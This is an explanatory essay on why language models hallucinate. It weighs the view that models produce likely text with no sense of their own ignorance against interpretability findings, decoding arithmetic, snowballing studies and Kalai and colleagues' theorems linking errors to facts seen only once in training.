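# Explaining Language Model Hallucinations as Likely Text from a Model with No Sense of Its Own Ignorance

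## The explanation and the four claims it makes

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. It builds an answer by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots run on such models. Some of their answers to factual questions contain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that the model presents as fact. According to one common explanation, hallucinations happen because a language model outputs the words it predicts are likely and has nothing in it that detects when it doesn't know something.

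In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. The Chinese model DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005. Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007. Kalai's dissertation dates from 2001, and none of the chatbots, which answered without searching the web, got the title or the year right. The researchers also asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

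### Tokens, training and internal state

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that a language model, in the strict sense, is a function. It takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that might come next. A chatbot is a larger program built around that function. It picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again until the reply is complete. The model computes many intermediate numbers between the input and the probabilities, and these numbers are its internal state. Users never see them, but researchers can record and change them.

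Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns this into an assistant, using examples of good answers, human preferences between answers, or rewards. It helps to distinguish the two stages because people often use what pretraining does to draw conclusions about hallucination in a chatbot that has been through both.

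The word "hallucination" came to language models from computer vision, where researchers had used it for distorted or invented objects in generated images. Some writers prefer "confabulation", which in psychology means filling a gap in memory with an invented account and no intent to deceive. (Others argue for "bullshit" or "guess", a dispute that turns on what a model would need in order to know its own limits.)

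### Who gives the explanation, and how

An early version comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog, Karpathy said that hallucination is in some sense all that language models do. He called them "dream machines". In his description, the user's prompt starts a dream based on the model's hazy recollection of its training documents. The result is usually useful, and people complain of hallucination only when it is false. Karpathy was describing the models of 2023, and developers have since done a good deal of post-training to get models to decline questions they cannot answer.

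The idea has lasted longer than those models, and later writers state it more strictly. Cuénod (2025), in a blog post, compares a person's story about a holiday at the beach, which the person remembers, with one about a holiday on the moon, which the person makes up. Cuénod argues that a language model produces both stories by the same process, in which numbers flow through matrices of other numbers and "there is no 'know' or 'don't know'". The model also cannot assign a probability to the truth of what it has written, because its only probabilities are for the next word. On this view, readers judge a text to be a hallucination, but nothing in the model corresponds to that judgement. Cuénod does not expect larger models or more training data to solve the problem.

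In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) tries to show how the process went wrong in one case. A machine-written biography of his friend Harry Shearer, an American actor born in Los Angeles, called Shearer British and misnamed his character in the film *This is Spinal Tap*. Marcus compares the model's output to a party game in which players fill in the blanks of a sentence such as "[name] is a [nationality] [profession] known for [something]". Shearer's name and the film's title appear together in so much text that the model connects them correctly. But Shearer also belongs to groups such as comedians and musicians, many of whose members are British, so the words around his name often appear near "British", and the model fills in that nationality. Marcus did not examine the model's internal state, so this explanation is a guess, but it fits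 the error well and explains why the false details look as plausible as the true ones.

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a similar account in a June 2025 conversation with Richard Dawkins, which Mácha (2026) quotes at the start of *Language Without Propositions*. Pinker attributes hallucinations to how models generalize from similar things in their training text, combining items that tend to go together even in cases where they never did. He adds that a model contains nothing corresponding to a proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Mácha, a philosopher, builds a theory on this second remark. He argues that truth is a property of propositions, so a model that represents meaning only at the level of tokens has nothing that could be true. He supports this partly with experiments on editing facts. When researchers corrected one model's answer about the capital of Namibia,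 the model became less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. Mácha takes this as a sign that models have no dedicated place for storing a fact. The experiment does suggest that facts share storage and interfere with one another, but it doesn't show whether a model processes a question about Russia differently from a question about a country that does not exist.

The fullest academic version is in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025), which describes text generation as a random walk. Given the text so far, *c*, the model assigns a probability *P*(*w* | *c*) to every token *w* in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Settings such as temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be drawn, change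 the probabilities but add no information about truth. True and false continuations therefore come from the same distribution, with "no internal symmetry break" between them. The paper also compares human judgement with the model's, stage by stage. Where people have metacognition, the ability to monitor what they know and how sure they are, it lists "forced confidence and hallucination" for the model.

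Other recent writing gives the same diagnosis more briefly. *Position* (2026), a paper on memory in AI systems, attributes hallucination to missing metacognition, arguing that a model keeps no record of where and when it learned something. The explanation also appears in public advice, such as the University of Florida Business Library's *Why Does AI Hallucinate?* (2026), whose author acknowledges help from ChatGPT and Gemini. Under the heading "Probability Over Truth", the library tells students that a model asked about something obscure calculates which answer fits a familiar pattern.

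### Plausible text and true text

All these accounts rest on a contrast between text that is plausible, or truthlike, and text that is true. Kalai and colleagues make the contrast exact by dividing a set of plausible strings into valid ones and errors. A hallucination is an error that contains a falsehood. "Kalai was born on 3 July" is false, but it has the same form as the sentence with the right date and would look equally reasonable to a stranger. Telling them apart requires knowing when Kalai was born. Each person has one correct birthday and, leaving leap years aside, there are 364 wrong dates that read just as well.

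The method often works because plausible and true text overlap a great deal. The most likely way to finish "The capital of France is" is also the correct way. The overlap shrinks when a fact is rare or arbitrary, because the surrounding text then gives little help in choosing among the candidates. A very common sentence can also be false. Mácha cites the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, which by his account appears in print more often than its correction. A model that repeats the myth has accurately learned text that was wrong. The dissertation titles are a different case because the chatbots seem to have had no particular source to repeat.

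Models also make errors about text that the user has supplied. Marcus mentions a test of 60 questions in which the models received the CNN articles containing the answers and still hallucinated in 15% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it said two or three. In both tests the prompt contained the information the model needed, so the model failed at reading or counting. Researchers often use the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" to separate errors about a supplied text from other errors, but they don't all define the words the same way. For Kalai and colleagues, an extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or external reality. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) defines it as a statement that the source cannot confirm, which may even be true.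 "Errors about the world" and "errors about a supplied document" are simpler terms. The subject here is the first kind, in answers that a model gives from its training without a web search.

### Four claims in one

Proponents usually present the explanation as a single thought. It contains at least four, and they need different evidence.

1. Training teaches a model to produce likely text, not true text.
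2. The probability that a model gives an answer says nothing about whether the answer is true.
3. Nothing inside the model registers that it lacks the answer.
4. The model therefore handles known and unknown questions by the same process and in the same tone.

Cuénod says all of this except the point about tone, which the blog post does not discuss. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make all four claims in more technical language, and describe the models' answers as fluent and often confident. But the claim about training does not imply the others, and much of the explanation's persuasiveness comes from moving between them without saying so.

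The claim about training is hard to dispute as a description of pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, notes that no statement in the pretraining text is labeled "true" or "false" and that the model sees only examples of fluent language. A training signal that depends on truth would count against the claim. Post-training can supply one, for instance by rewarding correct answers or by showing the model examples in which the right reply to an obscure question is "I don't know". How far it does so in practice is unclear, because the tests developers use to score models often reward a lucky guess. So the claim is right about base models, but for chatbots it depends partly on what their developers chose to reward.

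Even a pure next-token objective determines only what a model gets better at during training, not what it computes to do so. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The model had candidate rhyme words active in its internal state before it began a line, although the researchers had expected it to choose words one by one until it needed a rhyme at the end. When they suppressed the word "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. Nobody had trained the model to plan. If planning can develop because it helps with predicting text, then some way of telling familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones might develop too, since people write differently about the two. This doesn't prove that it does develop, but it means we can't conclude that a model contains nothing beyond text prediction just because it was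 trained only to predict text.

Cuénod supports the claim that a model's probabilities carry no information about truth by pointing out that they are probabilities of words. They are, but after "The capital of France is", the probability of the word "Paris" is also nearly the probability of an answer. Researchers can test the claim by asking a model thousands of questions with known answers, recording the probability it gave each reply, and checking whether the high-probability replies are right more often. If they are not, the claim stands. Any clear relation between probability and accuracy refutes it as worded, although a weak one might be of little practical use. The three birthdays hint at such a relation, though one question and three attempts cannot settle the matter. If the model had put nearly all its probability on one date, the three attempts would most likely have agreed. Their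 disagreement suggests that the probability was spread over many dates, as one would expect if the model had no particular date stored.

The explanation depends most on the claim that nothing inside the model registers a missing answer. To refute it, a researcher would have to find something in the internal state that differs between questions the model can answer and questions it cannot, including questions that were not used to find it. The evidence is stronger if changing that part of the internal state changes what the model does. Anthropic reports evidence of this kind from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which its researchers found a circuit that leads the model to decline a question unless activity associated with familiar names switches the circuit off. By interfering with the circuit, they made the model state that an unknown person, "Michael Batkin", plays chess. This is one small model, and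 Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts. Still, a single sound counterexample is enough to refute the claim that nothing registers a missing answer.

The weaker claim that the model has some signal of its ignorance, but an unreliable one, would survive such a counterexample. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, take roughly this position. They conjecture that models may be unable to separate their true answers from their false ones perfectly, in which case a developer who wants no errors must also give up some correct answers. They still think it is worth trying to make a model's wording match its own uncertainty, which would make no sense if it had none. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, likewise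 find that people and models can look quite similar in this respect, though many differences remain.

The claim about process and tone is informative only if it means that the model uses the same internal pathways for questions it gets right and questions it gets wrong. Evidence of different pathways would then count against it. If the claim means only that the same function, run repeatedly, produces every answer, it cannot be false. It would also tell us little, since the same brain produces everything a person says, and no one concludes from this that remembering and inventing are the same activity. Tone needs a separate test of whether the model hedges or declines more often on questions it would get wrong. A model might detect that a name is unfamiliar and still produce a confident biography, because post-training led it to write biographies in a confident tone. In that case, the claim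 that nothing inside the model detects the gap would be false, even though its tone gave no sign of the gap.

People who agree about training can therefore disagree about much else. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining by its nature produces errors, a stronger conclusion than most proponents of the explanation draw from it. Yet they also cite research in which a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answers are accurate. Shanahan once wrote that a bare language model "does not really know anything" because all it does is sequence prediction, and readers have more than once taken his paper to reduce language models to next-token prediction. He has since rejected that reading. He says he was discussing when it is appropriate to use words like "belief", and he does not hold that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor.

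The clearest practical disagreement is over whether hallucinations are inevitable. According to the University of Florida guide for students, they cannot be fully eliminated because the models are probabilistic by design. OpenAI says they are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Both sides accept that the model works with probabilities, but they disagree about whether it has any basis for deciding when to abstain. A program that replies "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but it is useless. Abstention helps only if the model abstains mostly on questions it would otherwise get wrong, which requires something in the model to differ between those questions and the rest.

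## How a language model arrives at an invented answer

A language model produces right answers and invented ones by the same steps, but the numbers at one of those steps can be very different. The easiest way to see this is to follow two questions through the computation.

### From scores to a chosen token

When a user types "What is the capital of France?", the chatbot program splits the question into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The network runs these numbers through its layers and ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. A score can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

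*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the differences between scores affect the result, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. If every candidate has an equally poor score, the probabilities still add up to one and the model still produces a token, because no result of the formula corresponds to giving no answer.

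Temperature stretches or shrinks the differences between scores. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it over more tokens (Machine Learning Mastery, *Decoding Strategies and Output Control*). The program then either draws a token at random according to the probabilities, as in Stanford's course slides, or always takes the most probable one. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes the second method, called greedy decoding, as the simplest strategy. With either method, the program adds the token to the text and runs the network again.

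### A capital city and a birthday

The scores in this table are made up for illustration. To keep the arithmetic short, the table shows each city or date as a single token and omits the rest of the vocabulary.

| Question | Candidate | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris | 10 | 99.7% | over 99.99% |
| | Lyon | 4 | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
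| | Marseille | 3 | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| Birthday of an obscure person | 1 January | 2 | 2.0% | 54% |
| | 15 June | 1.5 | 1.2% | 10% |
| | 3 July | 1.5 | 1.2% | 10% |
| | each of the other 362 dates | 0 | 0.3% | 0.07% |

For the capital, greedy decoding always gives Paris, and random sampling at temperature 1 gives it 99.7% of the time. For the birthday, greedy decoding gives 1 January, although that date has only a 2% probability at temperature 1. The reply "1 January" sounds as certain as "Paris". Lowering the temperature to 0.3 raises the probability of 1 January to 54% without adding any information about the person.

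The contrast matches what happens with real models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that models rarely get country capitals wrong, because the capitals appear many times in the training text. An ordinary person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. (They also prove that some errors on such facts are unavoidable after pretraining, a result that needs its own explanation.)

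On 11 May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues used DeepSeek's app to ask DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction "If you know, just respond with DD-MM". The model gave three wrong answers: "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01".

DeepSeek lists the app's temperature as 0.3 in its notes on the March 2025 version of V3, which was probably the version in the app by May. With the scores in the table, three attempts would produce three different dates about 99% of the time at temperature 1, but only about 37% of the time at 0.3, because the highest-scoring date would often repeat. Getting three different dates at such a low temperature suggests that the model's original probabilities were nearly equal. This is an inference from only three replies, since the researchers reported the dates but not the probabilities.

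A real date also takes several tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of each step. For "03-07", this means multiplying the probability of "03", the probability of the hyphen after "03", and the probability of "07" after "03-". If all 31 days and all 12 months were equally likely and the hyphen were certain, the date would have a probability of 1/31 × 1/12, or about 0.3%. The individual steps are more likely, at about 3% for the day and 8% for the month.

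### "I don't know" as one more candidate

DeepSeek-V3 was allowed to decline, but "I don't know" is also text, so the model would produce it only if it was likely enough compared with the dates.

Suppose the phrase counts as one more token in the birthday example, with a score of 3. At temperature 1, it has a probability of 5%, more than any single date. Greedy decoding would produce it every time, while random sampling would still give a date in 95% of replies. At temperature 0.3, the phrase would have a probability of 94%. If its score were 1 instead, its probability at temperature 1 would fall to 0.7%, and greedy decoding would return to 1 January. The dates have the same scores in both versions, so the model has equally little information about the birthday.

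That score comes from training. People who don't know a stranger's birthday usually write nothing about it, so ordinary text contains few such admissions of ignorance. When a biographer does write "date of birth unknown", the biographer is reporting a failure to find the date. A model that learns to repeat the phrase has learned a fact about the historical record, which may have little to do with the gaps in its own training. In their mathematical account, Kalai and colleagues count abstentions in the training text as valid responses and show that errors can remain even when abstentions are common.

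Post-training can supply examples that raise the score of "I don't know" after obscure questions. The prompt also matters. In a 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more often when the question stated a higher reward for abstaining. A condition such as "if you know" can therefore have an effect, but only to the extent that training has linked such wording to abstention, and that link was too weak in the three birthday attempts.

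### Why taking the likeliest token does not help

Always choosing the most likely token, instead of sampling at random, prevents a model that gives "Paris" a 99% probability from occasionally answering "Lyon". For the birthday question, the model would still be wrong, but it would give the same wrong date every time instead of several different ones. A user who repeated the question might mistake that consistency for knowledge.

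The most likely answer can also be wrong because the model learned false associations from its training text. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey of causes and remedies, notes that low temperatures reinforce whatever associations the model has learned, including false ones. If Marcus's guess about Harry Shearer is right, "British" was a likely word in that biography, and greedy decoding would only have made the error more consistent. Beam search compares several partial sentences and keeps those with the highest total probability, so it has the same weakness.

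Greedy decoding can miss a right answer that has more total probability than the wrong one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens that could begin it, including "Saint", "St" and "C", together had about 50% of the probability, but none had more than 24%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "Mos", the start of "Moscow", which had 31%.

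They looked for such cases in nine instruction-tuned models (trained to follow instructions) from the Qwen and Llama families. In 16% to 47% of wrong answers, the model had put at least 20% of its probability on tokens that could begin the right answer, and the share rose with model size. That range overstates how often the models had the answer available, because the same token can also begin a wrong answer. In about four-fifths of these cases, the model chose an acceptable first token and went wrong later, as when "Adam" led to Adam Levine instead of Adam Smith. In 3% to 10% of wrong answers, the model chose a wrong first token despite putting substantial probability on the right ones. In those cases, larger instruction-tuned models put more probability on the wrong token, up to 57% in the largest Qwen model. In base models the figure stayed near 30% at every size, which suggests that post-training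 made the wrong choices look more certain.

### How an early token commits the rest

Each later token has to continue from the ones the model has already picked. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not match the letters, and went on to describe a closed-end fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. A type of fund and a stock exchange were likely to come next once the text contained a fund's name.

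Zhang, Press and colleagues named this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often stated a wrong answer and then defended it with at least one false claim. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 87%. The models therefore produced many of the false claims because the claims fitted an answer they had already given, not because they lacked information.

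Researchers have since found the effect in newer models. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked long answers from three families of open models claim by claim. In the Qwen3 family, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported. The ratio was 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in a model about thirteen times as large. A hard topic could produce the same pattern by making all claims about it doubtful. To reduce the influence of topic difficulty, Chakrabarti compared claims within answers that contained both supported and unsupported ones, and the effect remained.

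Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable goes too far. On one benchmark, the smallest Qwen3 model's rate of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end, a relative increase of 14%. The largest model's rate rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%. The large model's rate rose faster, but it was still far lower at the end of an answer than the small model's was at the start.

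In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) studied how early a model commits to an answer by running each of 61 prompts 20 times through a small Qwen model. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two hallucinated answers. The two kinds of answer usually separated at the first generated token. Some separation is inevitable once the runs have different text to continue, so Akarlar also copied internal states from one run into another. Copying a state from a wrong run into a correct one made the answer wrong in up to 87.5% of trials, depending on the layer. The reverse swap corrected the answer in at most 33% of trials, compared with 10% when the model simply tried again. This fits the idea that a model slips into an invented answer more easily than it recovers from one. But each swap was tested in only 24 trials, and the controls tested only whether unrelated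 changes could correct a wrong answer, not whether they could make a correct answer wrong.

It is less clear whether models that write out their reasoning before answering avoid the problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Planting more errors lowered accuracy at turn 100, even in very large models, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), however, reasoning models tended to make similar errors when the prompt contained a failed attempt, and labeling the attempt as incorrect generally did not stop them. The strongest models were less affected. These experiments used arithmetic and puzzles, so they show that errors can spread through a text, but not how often this happens when a model recalls facts.

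Snowballing also doesn't explain the first error. Kalai and colleagues warn against blaming hallucination on models writing one word at a time, since people speak one word at a time too. The birthday replies support their view, because each was only a date, so no earlier false claim could have led to it.

### The spread that the reader never sees

Cuénod's statement that a model has no "know" or "don't know" fairly describes the steps, which are the same for Paris and for 3 July, but it leaves out the probabilities those steps produce. Before the program picks a token, the model assigns nearly all the probability to one answer for the capital question. For the birthday question, it spreads the probability thinly over hundreds of dates, a sign that it doesn't know the answer.

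The trace can be easy to miss even for someone who has the probabilities. In a full sentence such as "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July", most words are almost entirely predictable, and only the date is in doubt. In 500 full-sentence answers from a Qwen model, Yeom and colleagues found that the spread of probability was close to zero at most tokens and peaked around the one that determined the answer. The spread was wider on average when the answer was wrong, though right and wrong answers overlapped a good deal. Part of the spread can also come from different ways of writing the same answer, and a model with a strong false association may show hardly any spread at all. How well the probabilities track accuracy therefore has to be measured.

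Picking a token then hides the uncertainty. In Chakrabarti's Qwen3 models, the spread widened when an unsupported claim began and shrank by half within one token, because the next words were easy to predict again. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a related effect on multiple-choice questions, where models became more confident once an answer was in the prompt, even a wrong one. Later steps can still draw on the internal state from earlier ones, so some record of the uncertainty may survive inside the model. The reader sees only "03-07", and would see the same text if the model had given that date a probability of 99%.

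## Why training on true text still produces false statements

Under fairly mild assumptions, a base model trained only on true sentences would still make false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the first version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and Kalai and colleagues later extended it to cover questions and answers such as "I don't know". Models also repeat some of the falsehoods found on web pages, so the three wrong birthdays might instead have come from wrong birthdays in the training text.

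Kalai and Vempala begin with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, because people write many such sentences. If a program uses the same probabilities to write one from scratch, it will nearly always describe a lunch that never happened. Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting text, and developers then use the model to generate it.

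### Generating as a harder form of classifying

The proof by Kalai and colleagues compares generating text with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. They divide plausible strings into valid strings *V* and errors *E*, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. In the Is-It-Valid task, a program labels one string at a time as valid or erroneous. Half of the test strings are valid, drawn in the same proportions as in the training text. The other half are errors drawn from *E*, each equally likely.

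Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every string. Kalai and colleagues label a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and erroneous otherwise. (This threshold is the probability each error would have if the errors shared all the probability equally.) Their Theorem 1 then relates the two tasks:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

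The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The misclassification rate is the share of Is-It-Valid test strings that a classifier based on the model's probabilities labels wrongly. The ratio |*V*| / |*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as there are for a person's birthday. The last term, *δ*, measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model generates strings above the threshold and how often those strings occur in the training text.

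To see how the terms combine, suppose that in the training distribution (the source the training text is sampled from), the answer to a question about one person's birthday is the right date 80% of the time and "I don't know" 20% of the time. Both answers count as valid and the other 364 dates are errors, so the ratio of valid answers to errors is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The table applies the theorem to four imaginary models.

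| What the model does | Twice the misclassification rate | *δ* | Lowest error rate the theorem allows | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right date 80% of the time, otherwise "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Says "I don't know" 20% of the time, otherwise picks any date at random | 80% | 0% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 100.3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

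The model that picks dates at random has learned how often people answer but not what the answer is. Its probabilities do not distinguish the right date from the others, and the theorem's minimum for its error rate is within half a percentage point of the actual rate. The model that always abstains has the same misclassification rate but makes no errors, because it always says "I don't know". The training text says this far less often, so the model's *δ* is large. The model that always gives one wrong date also has a large *δ*, so the theorem sets no useful minimum for its error rate, even though it is always wrong. Poor calibration therefore allows a low error rate but does not guarantee one.

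### Why the proof works

A model's probabilities can misclassify a string in two ways, and the proof treats them separately.

The first kind of mistake is to label an error as valid, which happens when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the Is-It-Valid test, so the model generates a mislabeled error more than twice as often as it appears in the test. These mislabeled errors therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

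The second is to label a valid string as an error, because the model gave it too little probability. In the table's second row, this happens to the right date, which makes up 80% of the training distribution and so 40% of the test. If *δ* is zero, the model must also put 80% of its probability on strings below the threshold. Nearly all of that 80% must go to errors, since there are at most |*V*| valid strings below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|.

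This second step depends on a small *δ*, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces one. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to text that people wrote. Suppose strings above the threshold make up 30% of what a model generates but only 20% of the training text. Scaling their probabilities down by a common factor would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that *δ* equals the slope of the loss as that factor changes. If the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, the slope is zero at a minimum of the loss, so *δ* is zero too.

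A small *δ* is a weak requirement. A model that gave every string the same probability would meet it while knowing nothing about the language. It also differs from calibration in the usual sense, where answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, because *δ* compares the model's output with its training text at a single threshold. (Whether real models' confidence matches their accuracy is a separate, empirical question.)

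### Facts that appear only once

The theorem becomes more concrete for facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues model these as questions whose right answers were each chosen at random, independently of all the others. A model can then learn an answer only by seeing it. They define the singleton rate as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples *N*. With at least 99% probability, any training method then produces a model for which:

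error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / |*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − *δ*

Here |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million examples and a *δ* of zero, the correction terms lower this minimum by about two percentage points, to about 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 90%, so the formula gives no useful minimum.

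The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose there are ten mentions of birthdays: six of Einstein's, two of a local politician's, and one each from two obituaries. Half of the four people appear only once, but the singleton rate is two in ten. The error rate likewise applies to questions asked in the same proportions as in the training text, where Einstein comes up often.

The formula predicts errors about people whose birthdays never appeared in the training text. It uses the one-off birthdays, all of which the model may have memorized, only to estimate how common those people are. This method is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If we pick one of the ten mentions at random, there is a 20% chance that its subject appears in none of the other nine. The next mention should therefore have roughly a 20% chance of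 being about someone new.

The training data contain nothing about the right date for an unseen person. The main step of the proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues is to imagine that the right dates for unseen people are chosen only after training has finished. This doesn't change the result, because the training method never had access to those dates, and it shows why no method can do better than chance on them. The supplement also describes a simple calibrated program whose error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so for facts of this kind, calibration does not force a model to make many more errors than the formula requires.

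Experiments on small models support the relationship. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of one-off facts. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data. This made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved their hallucination rate, as the formula would allow. They used n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, so the experiments test the theory under conditions close to its assumptions, not in a chatbot.

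### Birthdays, spelling and capitals

Spelling shows why a model trained the same way can be nearly perfect at some things. "Greatings" is as much an error as a wrong birthday, but spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from other words, so it can reject a misspelling it has never seen. The misclassification rate is then low, so the theorem does not imply many errors.

Capitals follow no such pattern, since "Paris" can't be worked out from the word "France". But the training text repeats them so often that the singleton rate is close to zero, and the formula again requires no errors. For the birthdays of private people, a model has neither patterns nor repetition to learn from.

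A model that is badly suited to a task can still make errors however often it sees the correct text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older kind that predicts each word from the previous two, completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The last two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model must give "her mind" the same probability in both sentences, and likewise "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues put letter-counting errors in the same category, because language models receive text as tokens rather than letters.

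The theory is worse at explaining invented book and article titles, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors publicize their work, so titles usually appear on several web pages and should have a low singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references, and suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles. The title of Adam Kalai's dissertation probably appears in library catalogues and on academic pages as well as in the thesis itself. If so, the one-off formula doesn't explain the three false titles, and the more general theorem explains them only if the models had learned the titles poorly.

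### What the theorem covers

These results support the claim that training teaches a model to produce likely text rather than true text, but mainly for facts that the model can neither recall from its training nor infer from a pattern.

The theorem applies to any method that fits a probability distribution to text, including a hypothetical program that produced whole documents at once, so writing one token at a time is not the cause of the false statements. A document's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so learning to predict tokens and learning to predict documents are statistically the same goal. The theorem also does not depend on the transformer, the type of neural network behind current chatbots.

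The minimum error rate applies to calibrated models, which in practice means base models. Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models, which developers have trained further to behave as intended, "should be poorly calibrated" because they should not hallucinate. This sounds worse than it is. A model that gives the birthdays it has learned and abstains on the rest says "I don't know" more often than its training text does, so it has a large *δ*. Its confidence could still match its accuracy perfectly. Santosh Vempala, in a talk on the work by Kalai and colleagues, said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. (They blame its persistence in chatbots largely on how developers score models.)

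Some of the assumptions are unrealistic, such as error-free training text and a single way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect that dropping these would raise the error rate. Kalai and Vempala are more cautious about their own version, and note that some features of real text, such as documents with several facts, might lower the minimum.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Despite its title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* explicitly rejects the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. Others have argued for that conclusion on different grounds.

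Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's framework without requiring the model to be calibrated. They prove that a model which gives any probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly hallucinate. Suppose there are a million statements that the model has not seen, at most 1,000 of them are true, and the training data give no clue which. Each one has at most a 0.1% chance of being true. Whether the model spreads its probability over many of these statements or concentrates it on one, any that it produces will probably be false.

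This result is less sweeping than it sounds, because it counts a model as hallucinating if it gives false statements any probability above zero, even one in a trillion. The softmax formula gives every token some probability, so an ordinary language model meets that condition automatically. Das and Srivastava also prove minimum rates, but these depend on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can compute a sum it has never seen. The result also doesn't apply to a model that repeats what it has learned and otherwise outputs "I don't know", as long as that phrase appears in its training data. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on truth may reduce hallucination even in models that go beyond their training data.

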